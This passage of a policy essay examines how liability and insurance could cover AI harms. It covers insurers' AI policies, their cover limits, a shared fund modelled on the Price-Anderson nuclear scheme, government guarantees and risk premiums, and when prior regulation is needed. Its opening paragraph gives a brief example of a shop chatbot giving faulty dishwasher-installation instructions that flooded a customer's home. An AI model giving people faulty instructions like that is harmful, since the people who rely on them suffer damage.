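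Other insurers have started to sell AI cover. In March 2026 HSB, part of the German group Munich Re, announced a policy for small and medium-sized businesses, subject to regulators' approval. It could pay, for example, if a shop's chatbot gave faulty instructions for installing a dishwasher and the customer's home flooded. The start-up Armilla offers dedicated AI cover with Lloyd's of London, and the British insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to seven types of policy in June 2026. Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reports that some other British insurers are making similar changes, while American insurers still concentrate on exclusions.

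These policies are useful for ordinary accidents but far too small for a catastrophe. CSIS puts their upper limits at $25 million to $50 million per client, and reports that OpenAI has obtained only about $300 million of cover in total. GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that insurers could offer limits in the billions by 2030 if the industry cooperated on incident data, standards and models of catastrophic loss. Even $10 billion of cover would pay for only 1% of a $1 trillion loss.

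### A shared fund on the nuclear model

Nuclear power posed a similar problem in the 1950s. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limits what reactor owners have to pay but makes them all contribute after a serious accident at any one plant. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives these figures for July 2025.

| Source of money | Amount |
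|---|---|
| Private insurance for the site of the accident | $500 million |
| Up to about $158 million for each of 95 reactors | About $15 billion |
| A possible 5% surcharge on those contributions | About $0.75 billion |
| Total | More than $16 billion |

If that money runs out, Congress must decide whether more relief is needed, but has not promised any particular sum. The scheme, which now runs until the end of 2065, has easily covered claims so far. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island cost its insurers about $71 million, including legal costs. A much worse accident could exhaust the scheme. Japan's government has put the cost of the 2011 Fukushima disaster, including clean-up and decommissioning, at more than ¥20 trillion, well over $100 billion.

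CSIS wants Congress to prepare a similar scheme for AI catastrophes. Benjamin Gil Friedman proposes in Oxford Law Blogs (2025) that AI companies together cover any damages that one of them cannot pay, with riskier companies owing a larger share. Each company would have a reason to care how safely its rivals operate.

The nuclear industry's pool is an imperfect model for AI. It includes 95 reactors, but there are only a few leading AI developers. Five developers could raise $15 billion by paying $3 billion each, but a $1 trillion loss would cost them $200 billion each. They would also have to pay just after an AI disaster, when every AI company's value might have collapsed. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) adds that people may disagree about what counts as an "AI incident". The nuclear scheme also works alongside licences and resident inspectors, which AI lacks.

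A government guarantee can compensate victims when the companies' money runs out. AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* suggests adapting the American terrorism insurance programme, in which the government shares insurers' largest losses. But if developers pay nothing for the guarantee, taxpayers bear the risk and developers have no added reason to be careful.

Trout would have the government charge developers a premium for the harm they could not pay for, with riskier developers paying more. In the invented example, the fair premium for the $900 billion the developer could not pay would be $9 billion. The premium works like a tax on risk, and its advantage over punitive damages is that the developer pays even if no smaller harm comes first. But officials would still have to estimate the chance of disaster, and developers could save billions of dollars by arguing for a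 lower estimate.

### Where only prior restriction would help

Making developers pay for harm after it happens works well when they can afford it and victims can show whose system harmed them. That covers the accident at Flat 12A, the repairs at Hugging Face and perhaps even a $20 billion disaster at one of the largest companies. In such cases, knowing they may have to pay also gives developers a reason to look for dangers that no regulator has listed.

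A fund can spread the cost of larger losses but can't reduce the harm. The threat of a lawsuit also does little to deter a developer that believes its system is safe, or that expects to go bankrupt anyway if it is wrong. If the disaster would leave no court or no survivors, or would come without smaller failures beforehand, somebody has to be able to stop the developer before it acts. The same is true of irreversible steps, such as publishing the weights of a very dangerous model.

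Weil wants liability to be central to AI governance, while the critics Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see it mainly as a way to fill gaps until regulators act. Weil's case is stronger for harms that companies can pay for, but the critics' case is stronger when the harm is more than companies can pay. Trout (2024) also accepts that insurance can't fully replace regulation in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*.

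Restrictions may also block safe and valuable systems. A regulator could reduce this risk by requiring permission only for steps that could plausibly cause more harm than the developer and its insurers could pay for. Nobody can calculate that threshold exactly for an open-ended risk, but the regulator could start with a few recognisable cases, such as internet-connected tests of AI agents that can attack software, and add others as new incidents come to light.
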